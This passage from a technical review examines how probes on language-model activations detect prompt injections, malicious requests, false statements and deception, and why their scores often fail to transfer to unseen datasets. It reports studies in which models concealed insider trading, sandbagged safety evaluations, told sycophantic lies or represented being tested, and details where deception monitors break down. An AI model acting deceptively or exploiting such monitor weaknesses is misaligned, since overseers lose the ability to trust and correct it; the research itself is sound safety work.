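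The features in the last row of the table come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each stands for one concept. Fomin trained a probe on these features and measured how far each weight depends on a single dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is absent, its retention is

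rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

For example, a feature has a retention of 0.3 if its weight falls from 2.0 to 0.6 when Mosscap is left out and falls less when any other dataset is left out. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) are shortcuts by this definition. The share rises from 14% to 56% as the cutoff rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

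A feature can have low retention without being an artefact. For example, a feature that detects requests for a password might be a sound sign of an attack and still lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out, because few other datasets contain such requests. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 features that Fomin calls shortcuts, more than any other dataset. Deleting all 14 changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

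### Folds with only one class

AUROC is undefined for a fold that holds out a purely malicious or purely benign dataset, because computing it requires both positive and negative examples. Accuracy can still be computed, but it measures the share of attacks the probe detects when the dataset is malicious, and the share of prompts it correctly labels benign when the dataset is benign. A probe that labels everything malicious would score 100% on a malicious dataset and 0% on a benign one.

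Fomin's results for InjecAgent may be partly of this kind. The probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks when run on Llama-3.1-8B and none when run on Qwen-3.5-2B. InjecAgent's prompts contain tool descriptions in a special format, and none of the benign-only datasets in the collection consists of tool use. A probe that reacted only to the format would give nearly all of these prompts the same label, so it would score close to 100% if that label was "attack" and close to 0% if it was "benign".

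David and colleagues included benign tool use in their evaluation, using a dataset called xLAM. They tested five kinds of probe on layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, including a linear probe on the last token of the user's message and MultiMax, which selects the strongest signals from all tokens.

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Linear probe | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Only malicious | 100.0% | 6.6% |
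| xLAM | Only benign | 7.3% | 99.9% |

The linear probe and MultiMax both average about 53% accuracy across the two rows, although the first row alone would make the linear probe look perfect and MultiMax useless. The two rows come from probes with different training data, so they do not prove that either probe ignores the content of tool prompts. Holding out InjecAgent and xLAM together would be a better test, because the fold would contain both classes in a similar format and its AUROC could be computed.

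David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, handle missing classes differently. They rank each dataset's malicious prompts against one fixed pool of benign prompts from several sources, so they can compute an AUROC even for datasets with no benign prompts. However, if all the attacks in a dataset look different from everything in the benign pool, a probe can still rank them correctly by recognizing their format.

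### Fixed thresholds

Accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score above which the probe classifies a prompt as malicious. Fomin uses 0.5, as do David and colleagues, who reason that someone applying a probe to an unfamiliar source has no labelled examples from it to use in choosing a better threshold.

With a fixed threshold, accuracy can be low even when the probe ranks prompts well. In Fomin's data, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for Deepset and BIPIA (a set of injections in emails, code and tables) to 0.73 for Jayavibhav. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench requests. In David and Fomin, a probe on the same layer of the same model ranked a HarmBench request above a benign prompt 81% of the time, although the two probes' training data were not identical. Accuracy at a fixed threshold matters for deploying the probe as it is, while ranking matters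 for testing whether the activations contain the information.

### Pooled and per-fold AUROC

Pooling the scores of all folds gives a single AUROC and lets datasets with only one class contribute. But it compares scores from different probes. Suppose one probe gives malicious prompts a score of 0.9 and benign ones 0.6, while another, tested on a different dataset, gives them 0.4 and 0.1. Each probe ranks its own test data perfectly, so the mean AUROC is 1. In the pooled data, the second probe's malicious prompts rank below the first probe's benign ones. With equally large folds, one in four pairs of a malicious and a benign prompt is in the wrong order, and the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

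Ordinary cross-validation has less of this problem because its probes train on very similar data, whereas under LODO each probe trains without a different source. Fomin's collection is an extreme case because most of its datasets have only one class. Based on the dataset sizes, about 98% of the pairs that determine the pooled AUROC contain prompts from two different datasets, so two different probes scored them.

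Pooling can even push a score below chance. In the example with ten domains, holding out a harmful domain leaves four harmful and five harmless ones for training. A ridge probe without class weights then scores a row from the unseen domain at roughly the average training label, which is −1/9. When a harmless domain is held out, the average is +1/9. Every harmful row therefore scores below every harmless one, and the pooled AUROC is close to 0 even though the activations contain no information. Fomin and David and colleagues prevent this by giving both classes equal weight in training, but their probes can still differ from one another in other ways.

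David and colleagues report both versions. Their collection has 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. Because 22 of the datasets have only one class, they compute AUROC on the other seven. Under ordinary cross-validation, the linear probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.998.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over seven folds | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy over all 29 folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
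| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| Small neural network, all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax, all tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

A different probe scores highest in each column. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, has the highest mean AUROC but ranks third when the scores are pooled. The small neural network drops about 10 points with pooling, and the two linear probes drop about 2. David and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear probes still rank prompts well within a dataset, but that their scores are not comparable across folds.

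Fomin's 0.912 is a pooled figure, so some of the 8.4-point gap may come from shifts in the scale of the scores rather than worse ranking within datasets. On the six mixed datasets, the AUROC of individual folds ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard, so ranking did fail in some of them. Reporting the AUROC of every mixed fold and their mean would show how well the probes rank prompts within each dataset and on average. To include the other datasets without comparing scores from different probes, a researcher could keep one benign dataset out of training in every fold and use each probe to score it alongside the held-out attacks.

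### A study with two different test sets

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean accuracy of 0.90 on test data and 0.65 "out of distribution" for probes of harmfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This drop is not the result of a LODO test, because the two figures come from different classifiers on different tasks.

The 0.90 is the average for 55 probes, one for each type of harm, such as employment scams or weapons. Each probe learned to separate 10 harmful prompts of one type from 10 ordinary instructions, using the activations at all tokens. Training used 80% of the data, validation 10% and testing 10%. Shah and colleagues do not state whether they kept all the tokens from a prompt in the same split. If they did, each probe had only about two test prompts; otherwise, nearly every test token came from a prompt that also had tokens in the training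 data.

The 0.65 comes from a single classifier that uses the highest of the 55 probes' scores, tested on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 grade-school maths problems. The subject matter, the source of the prompts and the classifier all changed at once. Accuracy on HarmBench was high at intermediate layers and fell at the first and last ones, so the average across layers understates how well the best layers perform.

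The 25-point difference is therefore not an estimate of leakage, but it is still a reason to doubt that 0.90 measures how well the probes detect harmfulness in general. All the harmful training prompts came from one dataset and all the safe ones from another, so each probe could have learned to tell the two datasets apart. Shah and colleagues found that the 55 probes had almost the same direction and interpret this as a shared direction for harmfulness, but the probes would also have similar directions if they had all learned to separate the two datasets.

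### Leakage, new material and new labels

One objection to LODO is that the gap between random-fold and LODO scores doesn't measure leakage alone. Fomin's random folds put related prompts, such as attempts to extract the same password, in both training and test data. LODO prevents this by removing the whole source from training, but that also removes the source's subject matter, format and style. In Kapoor and Narayanan's terms, a drop caused by unfamiliar material is a failure to generalise, not leakage.

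Fomin did not run a split that groups siblings within each dataset, so the results don't establish how much of the gap comes from siblings. A researcher could find out by scoring the same probe design with random folds, folds that keep siblings together, and LODO, using the same number of training rows each time. The drop from random to grouped folds would measure the effect of siblings, and any further drop under LODO would measure the effect of leaving the domain.

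That further drop may also reflect a change in the meaning of the label. In Colored MNIST, one of the image collections in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the correct relation between image and label depends on the domain by design, and the same may happen by accident in collections of prompts. Fomin describes the attacks in Deepset as political bias and attempts to override instructions, and those in AdvBench as direct harmful requests. A request for a one-sided political text might count as malicious in Deepset and as ordinary writing elsewhere. A probe couldn't learn Deepset's rule from datasets that follow a different one. But even with other Deepset prompts in training, Fomin's probe classified only 80.2% of Deepset's official test set correctly, so most of the errors on Deepset under LODO don't come from leaving Deepset out of training.

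Fomin's main reply to doubts about the gap is that it also appears in mixed datasets, where recognising the source is not enough to predict the label. The gap averages 12.5 points across five mixed datasets and ranges from 3.4 to 22.2. This is good evidence that the gap isn't confined to single-class datasets. It doesn't distinguish leakage from new material or new labels as the cause, since a probe can also learn a mixed dataset's attack templates or labelling rule.

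The five exclude BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. With BIPIA included, Fomin gives an average gap of 41.1 points, but this can't come from the probe in the main results. That probe classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly under LODO, so its gap there is at most 36.9 points. Its other gaps are smaller, so its average must be below 41.1. The 12.5 figure may come from the same set-up as the 41.1.

LODO results also depend on which datasets a researcher includes. Fomin notes that the test understates the drop in real use if the datasets were built in the same way, and that it can overstate or understate the drop if they do not represent real traffic. Near-perfect scores on easy benign sources shrink the aggregate gap. The results do not cover attackers who adapt to the probe, whose prompts may differ from those in every public dataset.

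A probe's accuracy on a held-out dataset might depend on which other datasets it was trained on. Fomin and David et al. both held out OpenOrca, a set of benign instructions, and tested a linear probe on the same layer and token of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe trained on Fomin's other datasets classified 98.0% of OpenOrca prompts as benign, while the one trained on David et al.'s larger collection classified only 60.9% as benign. The studies fitted their probes with different software and penalties, which may explain part of the difference. For HarmBench, however, the two results were almost identical, at 42.8% and 43.0%.

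For a claim about new datasets, each dataset is one observation, however many prompts it contains. Fomin's 95% interval for the pooled AUROC is 0.911 to 0.915, but it treats the 105,000 prompts as the sample. The 17 LODO accuracies average 80.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the datasets were a random sample, a 95% interval for the average would be about 72% to 89%, and the accuracy on a single new dataset could plausibly be from 45% to 100%.

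## Transfer across topics and datasets in probes for truth and deception

Researchers who train probes for truth were holding out whole topics three years before Fomin applied leave-one-dataset-out testing to malicious prompts. They have held out more at a time over the years, starting with a subject such as chemistry, then a form of sentence, then a whole dataset or kind of lie. Scores have often fallen as the test material became less like the training material, and some have fallen below chance for a reason unrelated to split pairs.

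### Held-out topics

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For every topic except scientific facts, they took a table of properties and made false statements by copying a property from another row. A statement that the atomic number of hydrogen is 1 can therefore have a false counterpart that gives the number as 34. A random split of the statements could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Azaria and Mitchell instead trained on five topics, tested on the sixth, and repeated this for each topic.

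Their probe was a small neural network. Its average accuracy on held-out topics was 71.0% with activations from layer 20 of OPT-6.7b and 83.0% with layer 16 of LLaMA2-7b. Each figure is for the layer, out of five, that scored highest on the test topics themselves. They deliberately never trained a probe on the topic it was tested on, so it is unknown how much accuracy drops when a probe moves to a new topic.

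Accuracy varied widely by topic. For LLaMA2-7b, it was 92.2% on cities and 69.4% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the training data of language models contains more about cities and companies than about elements. Overlap between topics may also contribute, because some statements about companies name the country of the headquarters, much as statements about cities name the city's country. Holding out both topics together would show how much accuracy on each depends on training on the other.

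The probes did worse on statements that OPT-6.7b had written. Azaria and Mitchell trained on all six topics and tested on 245 such statements, which three people had checked. Across the five layers, accuracy ranged from 56% to 64% and AUROC from 0.66 to 0.76. Layer 20, the best layer for held-out topics, ranked fourth.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for the larger model LLaMA 30b. They added a dataset of 10,000 statements about capitals, which they say overlaps substantially with the one about cities. Because of this overlap, the 87% to 88% accuracy on cities doesn't show how well the probes work on an unseen topic.

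Their main test used negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In one version, they trained probes on every affirmative dataset except scientific facts and tested them on negated scientific facts. In the other, they added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

| Layer | Affirmative facts, topic held out | Negated facts, topic held out | Negated facts, affirmative facts in training |
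|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in affirmative statements. The third column of results is weaker evidence for this than the second, because the training data include the affirmative versions of the test statements. Those versions have the opposite labels, which may have lowered the accuracy.

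### Why a probe can rank a new dataset backwards

The 37% to 41% in the second column needs another explanation, because those probes had not been trained on any scientific facts. Marks and Tegmark (2023) offer one in *The Geometry of Truth*. They built small datasets, each with one topic and one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", along with negated versions. They trained probes on one dataset, or on a dataset combined with its opposite, and tested them on the others.

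In their account, activations may contain one feature that tracks truth in both datasets and another that tracks it in only one. The second feature might represent how closely a city and a country are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, and the statement that Paris is in France is true, while its negation is false. The probability that a language model gives to a statement behaves the same way. For LLaMA-2-70B, the log probability correlated with truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

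The additive model can include such a feature. Let f be its direction, scale its value to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ_A and ρ_B be its correlations with the label in datasets A and B. If d and f are perpendicular, a difference-of-means probe trained on A separates the classes in B by an amount proportional to

D + ρ_A · ρ_B · F

where D and F are the squared lengths of d and f. A negative result means that the probe ranks B backwards. With correlations of 0.85 and −0.63, this happens when f is more than about 1.4 times as long as d. If the researcher trains on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the correlation in the training data drops to 0.11, and f would have to be about 3.8 times as long as d to reverse the ranking. Marks and Tegmark accordingly expected training on both kinds of statement to improve generalisation.

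This below-chance effect can occur without siblings, unlike the one caused by split pairs. Grouping rows within dataset A doesn't remove it. Adding more rows from A doesn't help either, because D and F don't shrink as the training set grows, whereas a sibling's contribution does. Reversing the predictions would improve accuracy on new rows of dataset B, though it doesn't help on new questions when split pairs are the cause. However, the researcher needs labelled rows from B to know that the ranking is backwards.

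The dominant feature depends on the layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it somewhat later, and aligned with it later still. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a matching pattern in transfer. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on their own task from layer 4, but their AUROC on negated facts was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. They transferred well in the middle layers. *Truth is Universal*, which responds to the failure on negations, reports a classifier with 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

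### Eighteen datasets

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 study on LessWrong, trained 1,440 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of 18 datasets, 8 methods and 10 layers. It trained each probe on 400 questions from a single dataset and tested it on up to 2,000 questions from every dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out testing would instead have trained each probe on 17 datasets.

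The study reports each probe's "recovered accuracy", its accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. At layer 13 and later, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. Probes at earlier layers did poorly, and if none of them exceeded 80%, the share across all layers would be about 25%.

Recovering 80% of the best probe's accuracy can be a modest result. If the best probe for a two-choice dataset is right 90% of the time, a probe that recovers 80% of that accuracy is right 72% of the time, while guessing would recover 56%. The datasets also come from three earlier papers, each with its own style of prompt, and transfer was strongest among datasets from the same paper. Averaging only over datasets from the two papers that didn't supply the probe's training data would be a stricter test.

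The best probe recovered 92.8% on average. The author chose it by its results on validation questions from the same 18 datasets, then scored it on separate test questions. This guards against a score inflated by luck on individual questions, but the probe might do worse on a dataset outside those 18.

Results for hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements in a model's output, are less encouraging. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that every detector they analysed was close to random on unfamiliar data. They also found that much of the leading method's performance on the RAGTruth dataset came from a spurious correlation. When they controlled for it, the method did no better than a supervised linear probe.

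### From simple contrasts to realistic deception

A false statement can be an honest mistake, so a probe for deception has to detect more than falsehood. In 2025, Apollo Research trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two simple datasets. The first pairs each factual statement with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be deceptive. Each statement is missing its last five tokens, so the probe can't rely on whether the full statement is true. The second dataset contains replies in role-play scenarios.

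Apollo tested the probes in separate, more realistic settings, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The false-alarm rate may be higher for honest replies in scenarios that involve deception, because Apollo found signs that the probe partly detects text about deception.

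An independent replication in August 2026 tested a similar method on five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher ran these models on replies that the 70-billion-parameter model had written for Apollo's role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets. For each model, the researcher trained one probe per dataset and tested it on the other two, which gave 30 cross-dataset results. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out replies from the training dataset, and 0.468 on the other two datasets.

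That average includes probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging, which scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models. These probes consistently ranked deceptive replies below honest ones. The other 25 results average about 0.52. They don't contradict Apollo's results, because the models, training data and choice of tokens all differed.

The role-play replies are free dialogue, while the sandbagging replies are structured answers to multiple-choice questions. To test whether this difference mattered, the researcher ran a follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with two versions of each of 912 sandbagging replies, the original and a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer. The researcher averaged activations over either the whole reply or its last four tokens, and trained a separate role-play probe for each method.

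| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original reply | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The fixed sentence raised the score with one method and lowered it with the other. The difference between the two changes was 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), and 0.395 after the researcher corrected an error in how the code formatted the training replies. For the original replies, averaging only the last four tokens brought the AUROC above 0.5, so the reversal is not a fixed property of how this model represents deception.

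Formatting alone doesn't explain the reversal either. In exploratory tests, removing the markup tags from the original replies made little difference. The fixed sentence changes the content as well as the format, because it removes the reasoning that the labels were based on. On Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence had almost no effect with whole-reply averaging.

The choice of layer may be another cause. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained on role-play, tested on sandbagging and averaged over the whole reply. Their AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the replication. They used layer 15 of 32, while the replication used roughly layer 9 (27.5% of the model's depth). The truth probes above reversed in early layers and recovered in the middle ones, and deception probes may do the same. The two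 studies also processed the activations differently, so testing this would require applying the same procedure at every layer.

### Unseen kinds of lie

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on kinds of lie that were left out of their training. The researchers collected lies that language models had told in 12 settings. The models denied abilities they had, changed correct answers to please a user or gave false reasons for a choice.

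Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a transcript and answer whether the assistant had lied. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, rather than linear probes. They trained on half the kinds of lie and held out the other half for testing. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds seen in training, but AUROC on unseen kinds was about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

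Transfer worked best between similar settings. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read ASCII art also worked when models pretended to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Combining more datasets did not improve transfer. Transfer can therefore fail for detectors other than linear probes, but these results don't show how a linear probe would have scored on the same lies.

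### Does the model lack a shared representation?

A probe trained on one kind of deception may fail on another because the language model represents the two kinds separately. It may also fail because the model has a shared representation but the probe learned something else, or because the two datasets use the same label for different things.

Some evidence supports separate representations of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, mainly at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes transferred well between these topics, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 for sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's. Ying and colleagues also removed four directions that worked in every domain and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes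 still worked in their own domain but were close to chance in others, so the activations contain domain-specific information about truth.

But Apollo's results and the transfer among the five kinds of truth are hard to explain if nothing is shared. Ying and colleagues add that failed transfer can't prove that no shared direction exists, since a probe trained on one domain may not find it. A single probe they trained on all domains together did well on every one, including sycophantic lies.

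A probe trained jointly on several domains can succeed even if they share no direction. If seven domains each had their own direction, all at right angles, the sum of the seven would still separate true from false in every domain. But its separation relative to the noise would be only 1/√7 of what a single-domain probe achieves. With equal, normally distributed noise, an AUROC of 0.99 would fall to about 0.81. Ying and colleagues' joint probe was about as good as the best single-domain probes, so the domains probably share something. However, the joint probe had trained on examples from every domain, so its scores don't predict how it would do on a new kind of lie.

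Ying and colleagues also found that a measure of similarity between two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). For probes with weights w_A and w_B, and test data with covariance matrix Σ, the measure is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect on its own domain, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's will also do well there, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks. Computing the measure also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so researchers can't use it to predict poor transfer to a domain without labels.

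A probe may fail to transfer because the information is present but not at the tokens it reads. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on statements or short conversations did poorly on longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to think about truths and lies improved transfer significantly. The phrase may lead the model to carry the relevant information to the final tokens.

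### Do the labels mean the same thing?

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some language models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. If a truth probe correctly classified such a statement as not false, that classification would be scored as wrong on a deception dataset.

In one dataset, Ying and colleagues deliberately reversed the usual relation between truth and honesty. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against the user's request and counts as a lie. On these labels, a perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC of 0. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which the reversed labels could explain. The reversal explains less of the result in the other direction, where probes trained on factual truth scored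 about 0.55 instead of close to 0. The joint probe could fit both rules only if the activations also contained the combination of truth and instruction, like the XOR features that Marks probed for.

Labels can also be unreliable within a dataset. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check their labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. For one kind of sycophancy, 46% of the labels were unstable. The researchers suggest that some of these models were not lying strategically, because the wording of the prompt had determined the answer or the assigned role had changed what the model treated as true.

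In the replication on smaller models, the labels describe what the 70-billion-parameter model did. A model with 1 billion parameters may represent the large model's deliberately wrong answer as correct, in which case its activations needn't show any deception. But probes trained on sandbagging reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging replies for every model, even the smallest. A rule that used only the source of each question reached 0.946, so the probes could have got much of their score by detecting the kind of question.

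Bad labels can't explain every failure. *Did You Lie?* tested four detectors, including Apollo's probe, on 13 models trained to hold a false belief, and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence of that belief. The three detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. In Hopkins and colleagues' data, the large model Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked whether there had been a lie. The different kinds of lie therefore have something recognisable in common, though the score partly reflects agreement between two language models, since GPT-5 had settled the labels.

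### Remedies chosen with the test data in view

Several remedies have raised transfer scores, which seems to support the view that probes miss a shared representation. But a remedy chosen using labelled test data may not work on a dataset without labels.

Yoo and Skapars restricted their role-play probe to a few principal components of the role-play activations. They selected these from the top 100 by repeatedly adding the component that most improved AUROC on the target dataset. They learned the probe's weights only from role-play data but used target labels to choose the components. They scored each selection on target rows not used in the search and describe the result as an upper bound. With about 15 components, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on one insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

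This search could succeed even if role-play and sandbagging shared no representation. A component's role-play weight would still have the right sign for sandbagging about half the time, so the search could select, from 100 components, those that agreed by chance. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the gain comes from chance agreement.

Yoo and Skapars also selected components without using target data. For each component, a language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values and rated how well the contrast between them would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the insider-trading dataset and 0.662 on sandbagging. This is better evidence for a shared representation that ordinary training misses, but it comes from one model and one training dataset, and most of the gap on sandbagging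 remains.

In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) varied the instruction pair used to train probes. They compared 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT and found that the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, though they tried only three layers. They then wrote 23 pairs based on a taxonomy of deception that includes bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten deception datasets. The best pair for each dataset beat Apollo's original pair by an average of 0.108 AUROC. On one set of lies about known facts, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

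Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pair for each dataset using scores on that same dataset, so some gain was almost inevitable. If 23 independent scores varied around the original pair's score with a standard deviation of 0.056, the best would beat it by about 0.108 on average. Many of the probes gave similar scores, which reduces this effect. The rise of 0.323 on known facts is probably too large to be luck. They also picked a single probe to use everywhere, based on 50 rows from each of three test datasets. They excluded those rows from testing, but only the other seven datasets were entirely new to the selection.

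| Remedy | Result | Labelled test-domain data used |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, Ying and colleagues | From about 0.55 to high AUROC on sycophantic lies | Training rows from every domain |
| Components found by search, Yoo and Skapars | 0.706 to 0.929; 0.606 to 0.832 | Other rows of the target dataset |
| Components rated by a language model, Yoo and Skapars | 0.706 to 0.881; 0.606 to 0.662 | None |
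| Best instruction pair per dataset, Natarajan and colleagues | Mean gain of 0.108 | The scores being reported |

An organisation that knows which kind of deception it faces and has labelled examples of it can reasonably use those examples to choose components or instructions. To support a claim about unfamiliar deception, a researcher would have to repeat the whole selection in each fold of a leave-one-dataset-out test, using only that fold's training datasets.

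## Shortcuts that a grouped split does not remove

Suppose the team that wrote the 500 prompts put the phrase "without anyone finding out" in every harmful request and in none of the harmless ones, across all five domains. A probe can classify every prompt by that phrase alone. Holding out whole scenarios or a whole domain doesn't prevent this, because the harmful requests left in the training data still contain the phrase. The probe scores close to 100% on both tests, but it would also flag a harmless request to plan a surprise party without anyone finding out.

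The additive model needs one more part to describe this. Let x be +1 if a row contains the phrase and −1 if it doesn't, and let c be the direction in which the phrase shifts the activation:

h = m + t_k + s_i + y·d + x·c + e

If x equals y in every row, the two terms always sum to y·(d + c), so no probe trained on these rows can separate them, and accuracy stays high even if d is zero.

Splitting the same rows differently removes leakage between siblings, but it doesn't remove a phrase like this one, which appears on both sides of every split of the 500 prompts. Kapoor and Narayanan's broad definition of leakage covers such a cue, since the link between phrase and label comes from how the team wrote the data. But the fault is in the dataset, so the team can fix it only by writing new prompts.

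### A dataset that word counts can solve

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a cue of this kind in a dataset for testing evaluation-awareness probes, which are meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. The dataset's 400 prompts are either synthetic multiple-choice questions, labelled "testing", or real user requests, labelled "deployment". Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts without word order, and without using the model's activations. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.993 with folds that balanced the labels and kept identical prompts together. With permuted labels the AUROC was 0.515, and prompt length alone gave 0.595.

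Grouping hardly changed the AUROC, which was 0.994 without it. Only 5 of the 400 prompts repeat another prompt's text, so there was little for the groups to separate. The classifier had learned to recognise multiple-choice questions. It associated words such as "choice" and "choices" with testing, and "write" and "message" with deployment. Noël also got an AUROC of 0.993 on a set of harmful and harmless instructions from research on refusal.

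A high probe score on the 400 prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model represents being tested. Noël doesn't claim that word counts beat the probes, because the comparison would be unfair. The word-count classifier was trained on labels from the 400 prompts, while the probes are difference-of-means directions computed from a separate set of prompts.

Results from those separate prompts also depend on how the prompts are worded. Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of describing ordinary deployment, wrapped the same tasks in all 36 combinations, and computed a direction from each. Two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they came from the same combination but different tasks, and 0.37 when they came from different combinations. The wording also determined whether evaluation awareness seemed to rise or fall with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models,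 the correlation between the score and the logarithm of size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. Holding out tasks can't reveal this problem, because the tasks barely affect the direction, so a researcher would have to hold out wordings instead.

### What a text-only baseline can show

A researcher can check a probe dataset in the same way by training a baseline classifier on the text of the prompts, using the same training and test rows as the probe. A weak baseline makes the probe look better than it is, so it helps to try several. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies probes for unsafe requests, tried baselines built on single words, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length, and kept the character sequences because they did best. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small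 Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that the probe beats both a text classifier and always guessing the more common class.

This margin can be small even when the probe is far above chance. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used a probe to identify which of ten emotions a description expressed. The probe was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier based on word frequencies, so the activations added 9 points. The margin can also disappear for part of the data. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for different operations in a model's written reasoning and kept all text from each question on the same side of the split. The probes beat the text classifiers overall in all three models. The main exception was breaking a problem into parts, which models express in stock phrases.

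The size of the training set also affects a probe's margin over a text baseline. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the AUROC of a text classifier for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000. A text classifier has to learn what each word indicates from the labelled examples, whereas a language model has already learned which words are related. When examples are few, a probe may therefore beat the baseline by learning the same cue from less data.

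The margin is also an estimate with error. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, probed for differences between a benchmark's questions and comparable unseen ones to test whether a model had seen the benchmark during training, then subtracted an estimate of what differences in the text alone would produce. Across other random splits, that estimate's standard deviation was 1.3 to 1.56 times that of the chance results used for the significance test. Including this variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Researchers who report a probe's margin over a text baseline should recompute the margin and the baseline with several splits.

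A text baseline can succeed even when the dataset is sound. Whether a request is harmful depends on its text, and a word like "backdate" is legitimate evidence of fraud. The baseline's success is a problem if the words it relies on wouldn't predict the label where the probe will be used. The word "choices", for example, probably wouldn't separate tests from real use, because users also paste in multiple-choice questions.

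### Random labels cannot expose a cue

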